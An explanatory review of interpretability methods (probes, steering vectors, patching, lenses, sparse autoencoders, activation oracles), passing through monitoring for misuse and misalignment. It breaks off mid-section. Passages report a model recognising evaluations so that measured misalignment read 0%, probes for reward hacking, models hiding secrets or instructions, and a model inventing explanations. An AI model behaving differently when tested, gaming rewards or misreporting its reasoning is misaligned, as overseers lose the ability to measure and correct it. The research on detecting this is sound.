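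In November 2026, Reflection AI reported results for a probe that carries a small memory from token to token (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). The researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions in which a model works as an agent. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7%. The researchers set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set.

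That gap makes the probe look better than it is. The probe also flagged more harmless passages than Kimi K3 did (10.8% against 7.2%), though on inspection many of these seemed harmful after all. On the simpler question of whether a session contains any harm, the two were nearly equal, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe is mainly better at finding where the harm occurs, which is important for interrupting an agent at the right moment. It had also learned this policy from a huge set of examples, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt.

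Alfano and colleagues then kept the thresholds fixed and tried other kinds of input. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe raised false alarms in 0.56% and Kimi K3 in 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions rather than monitoring them continuously. On short, isolated requests, language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. They also replayed recorded attacks that had got past the model's own safeguards. The probe cut the share of all attempts that succeeded undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to it. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the system's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

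Companies also use probes to detect misbehaviour by the models themselves. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the activity and an agent that investigates. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. The company compared activations on simple code examples to find a direction that accompanies this behaviour. It reports that its probes catch cases missed by language models that read the written reasoning.

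To check that the direction was not an accident, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. The texts that most activate a direction can make even an arbitrary one look meaningful, but this is better evidence than a label invented after looking at the texts, because Goodfire had named the concept first and then found it in texts quite unlike the original code.

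Probes for misuse are convenient to check because people can usually tell from the text whether an alarm was right. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that this doesn't work for internal deception, because the output alone doesn't show whether the model was deceiving anyone. Without trustworthy labels, researchers can't properly test the probe. Model updates are another problem. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one saved version of a model represents things.

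### Steering vectors

Making a steering vector requires two sets of prompts that differ in one concept and match in everything else. The vector is the difference between their mean activations at some layer:

v = mean(x on set A) − mean(x on set B)

To steer the model, a researcher replaces each activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers away from the concept. Suppose prompts mentioning a test give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), while prompts mentioning a real user give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The means are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and v is their difference, (3, −1). With α = −1, a new activation (5, 0) becomes (2, 1), which is closer to the real-user mean than to the test mean.

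Subtracting v four times gives (−7, 4), which resembles nothing in either set. Later layers have never processed such a vector, so the model may start to repeat itself or write nonsense. A strength too low to damage coherence may have little effect on the behaviour, so researchers must search for a workable value. The vector also includes any other difference between the sets. If the test prompts were more formal, subtracting v will make the model less formal too.

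### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the test it recognised

The best-known use of a steering vector comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In the company's usual tests for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate fell to 0%. According to Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had become much better than its predecessors at recognising when it was being tested. The tests therefore no longer showed how it would behave with real users.

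Anthropic's interpretability researchers made a steering vector by contrasting prompts that told the model it was being tested with prompts that told it a real person was using it. When they subtracted this vector as the model repeated the tests, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

The true rate may be higher than 8%, because steering only partly solved the problem and the model may still have behaved better than it normally would some of the time. It may also be lower, because interfering with activations can cause bad behaviour by itself, which researchers can check for by subtracting random vectors of the same length. The result is better evidence that the 0% was unreliable than that the true rate is 8%. Other tools have since found similar things. The paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports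 that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appear in a model's internal representations during tests, and that removing those representations can bring out malicious behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used translators to find unspoken awareness of testing in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

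People keep returning to the Sonnet case because nobody had planted the behaviour and a company needed the answer before releasing a product. Black-box methods were also at a disadvantage. A prompt insisting that the conversation is real may look like something a tester would write, and asking the model whether it suspects a test reveals only what it says it suspects. Nanda stresses that the successful method was crude and that years of work on reverse engineering whole networks had contributed nothing to it. Still, the researchers could build the vector only because they already suspected that the model recognised tests.

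### Activation patching

Steering shows that moving an activation in some direction changes the output. Activation patching asks whether the information at one particular place matters, by running the model on prompt A and replacing one activation with the corresponding one from prompt B. Researchers often measure the effect as

effect = (d_patched − d_A) / (d_B − d_A)

where d is the difference between the scores of two possible answers. Take the earlier prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas as A, and the matching one about Oakland as B. Let d be the score of "Sacramento" minus the score of "Austin". If d is −4 for Dallas, 6 for Oakland and 1 for the patched run, the effect is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch has carried over half of the difference.

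Patching requires a pair of closely matched prompts and a hypothesis about which layer and token to try, although a researcher with enough computing time can try them all. Unlike a probe, it provides evidence that later layers use the information. But the replaced vector contains everything that differs between the two runs at that place, so a large effect doesn't show which difference mattered. A small effect can also mislead, because the model can reach "Austin" by its shortcut as well, and patching only the route through "Texas" may leave the answer unchanged.

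Swapping less of the vector helps with the first difficulty. The Jacobian lens paper takes two directions that each stand for a word and exchanges the amounts of the activation along them. An activation with 5 units of "Texas" and 1 of "California" would end up with 1 of "Texas" and 5 of "California", and everything perpendicular to both directions would stay the same.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

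Both lenses turn an activation into a ranked list of words. The older one, the logit lens, treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it were the final one:

logit lens(x) = softmax(W · norm(x))

W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. Suppose, as before, that W has the rows (2, −1) for "Austin" and (1, 1) for "Dallas". Without rescaling, the activation (1, 3) scores −1 for "Austin" and 4 for "Dallas", so the lens ranks "Dallas" first.

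This assumes that directions keep their meaning from layer to layer. However roughly true that is of neurons' outputs, in early layers the logit lens tends to produce gibberish. The Jacobian lens corrects for the changes that happen on the way. For each layer L, the researchers compute a matrix

J_L = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_L,t

The derivative measures how the final vector at token t′ would respond to a tiny change in the layer-L vector at token t. The average covers all tokens t, every t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts. The readout is then softmax(W · norm(J_L x)). Suppose that, on average, the later layers swap the two numbers in the vector. J_L then turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), which scores 5 for "Austin" and 4 for "Dallas", so the same activation now ranks "Austin" first.

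Averaging matters because the derivatives from a single prompt mostly reflect how the model uses a concept in that prompt. The average shows what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. In one example, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, while the lens listed "halfway" and "done" along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that when the Qwen model read ambiguous sentences, the lens listed Chinese characters for "what does this mean". Early evidence suggests that this representation helps the model process such sentences.

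A lens needs only access to the model and some ordinary text, not labels or a hypothesis about the content, so it can find concepts that nobody would have trained a probe for. The basic version can list only words that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. It also replaces all the later layers with one matrix, so it can miss whatever those layers do differently in different contexts. A concept may be in the activation even if the word for it is not on the list. Words that do appear still need interpreting, since "fake" could describe a test or a forged painting.

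Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a refinement called the J++ lens. The original lens gives every token equal weight, including those with very noisy derivatives. Suppose three groups of tokens give 1.0, 1.2 and −8 for one entry of the matrix. The plain average is about −1.9, but without the third group it is 1.1. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also changes how the derivatives are computed and filters out spurious words. It still produces one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the original lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they describe this result as preliminary.

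### What the user has to know already

These simple tools have been valuable for two quite different problems, monitoring for misuse and repairing a test that a model could recognise. The evidence is strongest for monitoring, where probes have performed nearly as well as language models on labelled data with a tiny fraction of the computation. In the Sonnet case, the true rate was not known, so no comparison with it was possible. Reward hacking would be a third problem if other groups confirm Goodfire's results. Patching has helped to explain individual answers, such as "Austin", which is useful science, but it hasn't been compared with a simpler method on a practical task. The Jacobian lens has less support so far, since it did not clearly beat a simple word count at detecting hints that a model followed without mentioning them.

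Most of these tools require someone to choose the concept in advance. A probe for cyberattacks won't detect help with biological weapons, and Alfano and colleagues expect each new kind of harm to need its own data, policy and tests. Nobody can label examples or write contrasting prompts for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has imagined. Researchers can get ideas from a lens, but its output is only a list of words.

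SAEs are meant to fill this gap. After spending most of 2024 on them, Nanda and his team concluded that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations but performed worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept was already known. However, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes built on SAEs outperformed probes on raw activations.

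## Sparse autoencoders: a general dictionary of activations

Much of the field worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024 because they don't require anyone to choose a concept in advance. Researchers hoped to train one dictionary for a layer once, then use it to read any activation there and do better at every later task, from detecting misuse to steering.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers f, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder then adds up the entries' directions in those amounts:

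f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one entry's direction, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The function σ sets most of the numbers in f to zero. In the version that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe, σ keeps a number only if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE has learned for that entry. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active entries)

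The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation, and λ is the penalty for each active entry. The earliest SAEs instead penalised the sum of the entries' values, and another design keeps only the K largest entries.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has four entries, which someone has labelled:

| Entry | Direction | Dot product with the activation (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
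| Texas | (1, 0) | 3 |
| capital city | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Austin | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| river | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

If the encoder uses these same directions, with no biases and a threshold of 4.5, only "Austin" stays active. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly, so the loss is λ. Three units of "Texas" and four of "capital city" would also rebuild the activation exactly, but the loss would be 2λ, so training favours "Austin".

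For the activation (3.5, 4), "Austin" alone gives (3.18, 4.24), with a squared error of 0.16. Adding 0.4 of "river" removes the error. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each entry used, so "Austin" alone has the lower loss if λ is 1 (1.16 against 2), but the pair has the lower loss if λ is 0.1 (0.2 against 0.26). Whether "river" appears in the description therefore depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

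Real dictionaries often have between 16,000 and a million entries, of which perhaps 10 to 150 are active at once. A language model usually labels the entries.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes an activation but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it takes an MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. Its error is ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the decoder's output. As in an SAE, only a few entries of the encoder's output may be active.

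This makes it much easier to trace how one part of a computation affects another. As McDougall and colleagues explain, if researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder entries in different layers become linear. The contribution of an earlier entry i to a later entry j is

contribution = f_i × (d_i · e_j)

where f_i is the earlier entry's value, d_i is the direction it writes and e_j is the direction the later entry reads. Suppose a "Texas" entry has the value 5 and the dot product is 0.4. It then adds 2 to the input of a later "Austin" entry. If that input totals 2.5, "Texas" supplied most of it.

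Calculating these contributions for all the active entries gives an attribution graph, which links the tokens of the prompt to the predicted word through the entries in between. Lindsey and colleagues used such a graph to find the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Their readable stand-in for the model consisted of cross-layer transcoders, whose entries read at one layer and can write to every later one. One reason for this design is that a model may spread a single feature over several layers, and separate dictionaries would then each contain only part of it. But the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. A smaller alternative, the skip transcoder, adds an ordinary matrix from input to output, which handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour and leaves the entries to describe the rest.

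An attribution graph describes the stand-in, so researchers have to check it by intervening on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. Because attention is held fixed, the graph can show what information about Dallas did once it reached the last token, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". If someone has mislabelled an entry, the graph will also contain a false step.

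### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they ought to help with some task outside interpretability. Classification is a natural choice. A probe that uses a few meaningful SAE entries should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activation values.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no datasets. One covers whether a headline ran on the front page, and another whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of ordinary classifier trained on the raw activations.

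The researchers simulated a practitioner who chooses a method for each dataset by its score on validation data, and checked whether adding SAE probes to the options raised the score on separate test data. This avoids favouring whichever side had more attempts, as picking the best result after the fact would. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse overall than without the option. SAE probes didn't help on average when training data was scarce or one class was rare. Logistic regression did better than SAE probes on average when the researchers corrupted the labels or when the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts.

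As an example of the last problem, one entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the entry did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anyone who read only its English examples would have thought the label "living room" was right.

Kantamneni and colleagues also explain how an earlier Anthropic study could have found a small advantage for SAE probes. That study used one dataset and took each entry's highest value across all the tokens of a prompt. On 60 datasets, SAE probes of this kind beat ordinary probes that read only the last token 19.6% of the time. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, through a simple form of attention, the figure fell to 8.7%, so over half of the wins had depended on a weak baseline. This is a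 reason to be cautious about any single favourable comparison, including the one in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's safeguards, and new harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE entry couldn't even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 entries could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further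 on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team then trained ordinary probes on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the originals. The score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 for the SAEs with extra chat training). The SAEs had lost some information about harmful intent, and a test on familiar prompts alone would hardly have shown the loss.

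This doesn't prove that the dictionaries were wrong. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case probes that use only a few dictionary entries would struggle even with a perfect SAE. But they consider that a problem too, since harmful intent is the kind of concept people want to detect.

### Steering

Researchers can steer with an SAE by setting one entry to a high value, decoding the result and adding back the part of the activation the SAE did not reconstruct. They can also add the entry's direction to the activation, as with any steering vector.

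Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did the latter for 500 concepts, which they took from the published labels of SAE entries. Two Gemma 2 models answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to work the concept into the answer. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects the concept in a text:

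| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
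| SAE entry, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs steered models better than linear probes did but worse than the difference in means, and all three did far worse than prompting. The comparison especially favors prompting, because developers train models to follow instructions.

The last two rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose entries using examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the published labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Choosing entries using examples did not improve steering, though.

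In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better labels for steering. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users add tags such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the SAE entry whose activity best predicted it. After some filtering, they kept the 50 best matches. On several of the site's forums, steering with these entries scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but below prompting.

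This is good evidence that SAEs contain more useful directions than the first benchmark suggested. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that best matched an entry, and prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels. Their method also needs labelled data, and the main attraction of SAEs was that they didn't need any. They don't recommend this kind of steering for products because they consider it "controlled damage" to the model.

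SAEs have clearly outperformed other methods at controlling models in a few cases. Smith and colleagues mention an experiment in which SAEs were better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. They note that this is a simple concept, which an SAE is likely to capture easily.

### Discovery without a hypothesis

SAEs have done better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. While preparing the data on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues looked at which entries best separated the two classes and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the SAE probably contributed to the linear probe's 0.999.

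Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One entry responded mainly to punctuation, and it separated ChatGPT's writing from people's because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another entry often conflicted with the official labels where the labels seemed to be wrong. Labels chosen by a vote of three language models differed from 25% of the official ones.

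However, the researchers could find both problems without an SAE. For the punctuation, they ran an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and read the passages that activated it most. An SAE still has practical advantages. Many of its entries already have labels, and it can separate patterns that a probe blends into one. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks using probes alone.

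Researchers have also used SAEs to make discoveries about the models themselves. A team at Google DeepMind found that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing named in the prompt. Training a probe for this would have required someone to think of sorting names by whether the model could recall facts about them. Now that the distinction is known, anyone can sort names that way and train an ordinary probe. Other researchers have used SAEs to find signs of a model planning ahead and to uncover a hidden goal in an auditing game, although searching the training data by meaning also worked well in that game.

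### Why lower error settled so little

While researchers were developing SAEs, they mostly judged new designs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active entries. A common measure is

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean(x)‖²)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. Newer designs scored higher on measures like this. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, they found no statistically significant improvement in probing.

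One problem, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, is that explained variance measures the size of an error but not its effect on the rest of the model. A tiny error can change the answer if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on, while a much larger error in another direction may have no effect. So nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for a particular task.

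A more basic problem is that different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. In the example above, "Austin" rebuilds (3, 4) perfectly, and so does "Texas" together with "capital city". The sparsity penalty favours "Austin" only because it uses one entry instead of two. Even if the network stores the two parts separately, the "Texas" entry will not activate on texts about Austin, so someone using it to search for texts about Texas will miss them. Researchers call this feature absorption.

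*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often SAEs recover the right dictionary, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all from among the most common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each activation, found 43%. When all the features were equally common, this design found 99.9% of them, while one of the others found three out of 3,200.

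Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, keeping the 73,728 dictionary directions near their random starting points. Explained variance was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for normal SAEs. The constrained SAEs nearly matched normal ones on how well a language model could describe their entries (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a single entry (0.69 against 0.72). They did about as well at changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone (0.73 against 0.72).

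The rule that kept each direction near its random starting point still let it move a long way. A vector of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a new direction, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions barely overlap. SAEs with completely fixed random directions did clearly worse at rebuilding activations (0.58) and at changing facts (0.57 to 0.62). The experiment therefore shows that a half-random dictionary gets nearly the same results as a fully trained one on the usual measures, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing. Probing with a single entry was the weakest test, since even the completely random directions matched normal SAEs in one setting. With tens of thousands of entries, most concepts will match a few by chance.

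Another check that needs no known features is to train the same SAE twice and compare the dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that two runs on the same data may yield different concepts, in which case at most one of the dictionaries can be the network's own list of concepts. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured agreement between runs on Pythia-160M, a small open model, using SAEs with about 32 active entries. The design that reconstructed activations best, explaining 0.96 of the variance, had the lowest agreement on one measure, scoring 0.51 where 1 is a perfect match. The original design explained only 0.84 of the variance but scored 0.82 for agreement.

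### DeepMind's decision and the replies

In 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. Their own probing results alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had found similar failures in probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. No single failure meant much, since nobody knew which tasks would suit SAEs best. The team was more worried by how hard it was to find successes. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, there should be plenty of convincing cases of SAEs beating simpler methods.

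They still expected SAEs to help with investigating mysterious behaviour, and advised researchers who continued working on them to study particular flaws, such as feature absorption, instead of pursuing lower error. They saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, because a small change to the training loss reduced absorption.

agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, defends further work while admitting that SAEs had been no help in the author's own research. On this view, they are the best attempt so far to break a model's thinking into concepts, and nobody can fully understand a model without finding those concepts. The argument is about what a much better SAE might do, so the poor results so far don't refute it. But it assumes that there is a definite list of concepts to find, which Smith and colleagues doubt. It also has a rival in Cammarata's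 claim that the network's own neurons already provide readable parts.

*Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* takes a middle position. It calls working on a more ambitious kind of SAE reasonable, provided that someone has a promising idea and doesn't confuse this with believing that current SAEs are great. Some 2026 research fits that description. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, compares SAEs with older dictionary-learning algorithms, which often recover the same dictionary each time but are too slow for the billions of tokens a modern model requires.

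Companies have kept releasing dictionaries. In December 2025 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every SAE for a base model has a counterpart for the chat version, but only the two smallest sizes have cross-layer transcoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the transcoders for attribution graphs, and SAEs on the residual stream for finding features connected with a behaviour. In 2026 Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope*, which contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven of its Qwen models, and anyone can browse entries on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page. Training a full set of SAEs takes a lot of compute for a tool that seldom beats a probe, but researchers who use the covered models can now look through a finished set for unexpected entries with little effort.

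## Translators trained on questions: activation oracles

An SAE represents an activation as a list of active entries, whose labels may be wrong, and the researcher still has to work out what the combination means. A translator answers questions about the activation in sentences, and researchers can choose which concepts to ask about after it has been trained. The drawback is that the answers come from a second language model, so they may reflect that model's own knowledge and tendencies rather than what is in the activation.

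### From Patchscopes to LatentQA

The simplest translators need no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) has a model interpret its own activations by writing text. The researchers run the model on one prompt, save an activation, and run the model again on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as a question mark. At some layer of the second run, they replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one, then read what the model writes next.

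The second prompt determines what the researchers learn. The prompt "dog → dog; seven → seven; ?" encourages the model to name whatever the vector represents. "Tell me facts about ?" shows whether the model has worked out who or what a name refers to. For example, activations for the last word of "Alexander the Great" produced text about Great Britain when patched in from early layers, about the Great Depression when taken from somewhat later layers, and about Alexander himself when taken from still later ones. The logit lens is a special case of this method, in which the saved vector goes straight to the last layer.

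Patchscopes clearly outperformed trained probes on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense, and did about as well on five of the others. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the rest of the model can add information after the patch. If the second prompt is "The capital of ? is" and the model correctly outputs "Paris", the vector only had to identify France, because the rest of the model can supply the capital.

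Another weakness is that nobody has trained the model to read vectors in the middle of an unrelated prompt. Barez and colleagues explain that LatentQA addresses this by training a model to read activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) put instructions, such as one to talk like a pirate, in front of ordinary messages. They recorded the model's activations on each message and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. They then trained a copy of the original model to give those answers when it received the activations in place of text.

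### How an activation oracle works

Earlier researchers had trained such translators for narrow purposes, such as describing the assumptions about a user encoded in a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted one that could answer any question about any activation. Their oracle is a copy of the target model (the model under study) with an adapter of extra weights. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation and a question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

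After the oracle's second layer, the software adds an activation to the vector at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector, v is the target model's activation, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), then v / ‖v‖ is (0, 1) and h′ is (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives an activation's direction but not its length. This scaling lets one oracle accept vectors from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjustment. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation because replacing h, as Pan and colleagues did, made the vectors grow far too large during training.

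They trained the oracle on three kinds of data. The first is Pan and colleagues' questions about hidden instructions. The second is yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, drawn from seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 neighbouring tokens and must predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. The third kind needs no labels, so researchers can make any amount of it from any text. It supplied about 600,000 of the roughly one million examples. Training took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

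The oracles benefited from more varied training data as well as more of it. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on one, two or all three kinds of data and tested them on twelve combinations of model and task. Oracles trained on all three kinds did best in ten. With Qwen3-8B, training on all three also gave better results on most measures than training on only the first two, when both training sets had 400,000 examples.

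### The first tests, and what prompting could do

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles mainly on models that other people had trained to hide something or that the team had fine-tuned itself. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, before these changes.

In one test, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had a secret word, such as "moon", which it would hint at but never write. The researchers collected activations from prompts that asked for the secret, then asked the oracle a direct question. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Another test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that obeyed instructions written in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, without revealing them. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. It also did better than earlier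 internal methods at identifying the gender a model had learned to assume for its user.

The fourth test compared fine-tuned models with the originals. Researchers had trained six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They ran each model and its original on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the result. An AI agent read the description and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. The average score was 2 out of 5, which corresponds to naming the right subject. An earlier method scored the same, but it needed tuning over about 100 runs, whereas the oracle worked immediately. One trained oracle did well on such different tasks, which is good evidence of generality, although in every case someone had planted the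 answer.

Prompting was a stronger competitor. The best black-box method had the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat it on two of the three kinds of secret, but not on the hidden instructions. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Activation Oracles* gives a likely reason. The model with hidden instructions has learned to decode base64, so a prompt that gets around its secrecy can make it decode the whole instruction. In the comparison of fine-tuned models, both internal methods were only slightly better than black-box ones. Karvonen and colleagues also found that their oracle could detect when a model was making up facts, but simple prompting also did this well. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *I sort of think of activation oracles as “chain of thought monitoring, but for activations”*, observes that writing the first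 words of a model's answer for it mostly outperforms oracles in auditing tests.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle's answer comes with no indication of what in the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to fix this by making every answer pass through a short list of concepts. An encoder, much like that of an SAE, turns each activation a into

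a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

W_enc scores 32,768 concepts, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and W_emb turns those 16 back into a vector, a′. A decoder, which is a copy of the target model with an adapter, receives only a′ and the question. The encoder never sees the question, so it has to pick concepts useful for answering many different questions. Steinhardt (2025) explains in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* that this bottleneck is meant to keep the answers grounded in the activations.

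The encoder and decoder are trained together to predict text, whereas an SAE is trained to rebuild activations. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads 32 tokens of a web page. The encoder processes the target model's activations on the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens of the page. After training on 72 million tokens, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumed about its users.

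They then tried the system on jailbreaks, asking it what the assistant was thinking about before it replied. For a jailbreak that disguises a request for dangerous instructions as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while LatentQA and direct questions to the model stayed below 30%. In another test, the researchers gave the model the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the answer, the model tended to make up a clever calculation, while the trained decoders usually mentioned the shortcut.

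But the bottleneck often made the answers worse. On the most complicated jailbreak, removing it more than tripled the success rate. The version without the bottleneck was also the best at revealing the shortcut, and LatentQA was almost as good.

In return, people can check which concepts an answer used. Llama usually explains its refusals by referring to the user's safety. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. A law-related concept was among the most active in 48 of 50 refusals, but this is weaker support than it appears, because the concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events. The evidence is better for Llama's mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and date concepts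 were active more than 90% of the time. The list of active concepts alone doesn't provide causal evidence, but earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

### Where an answer comes from

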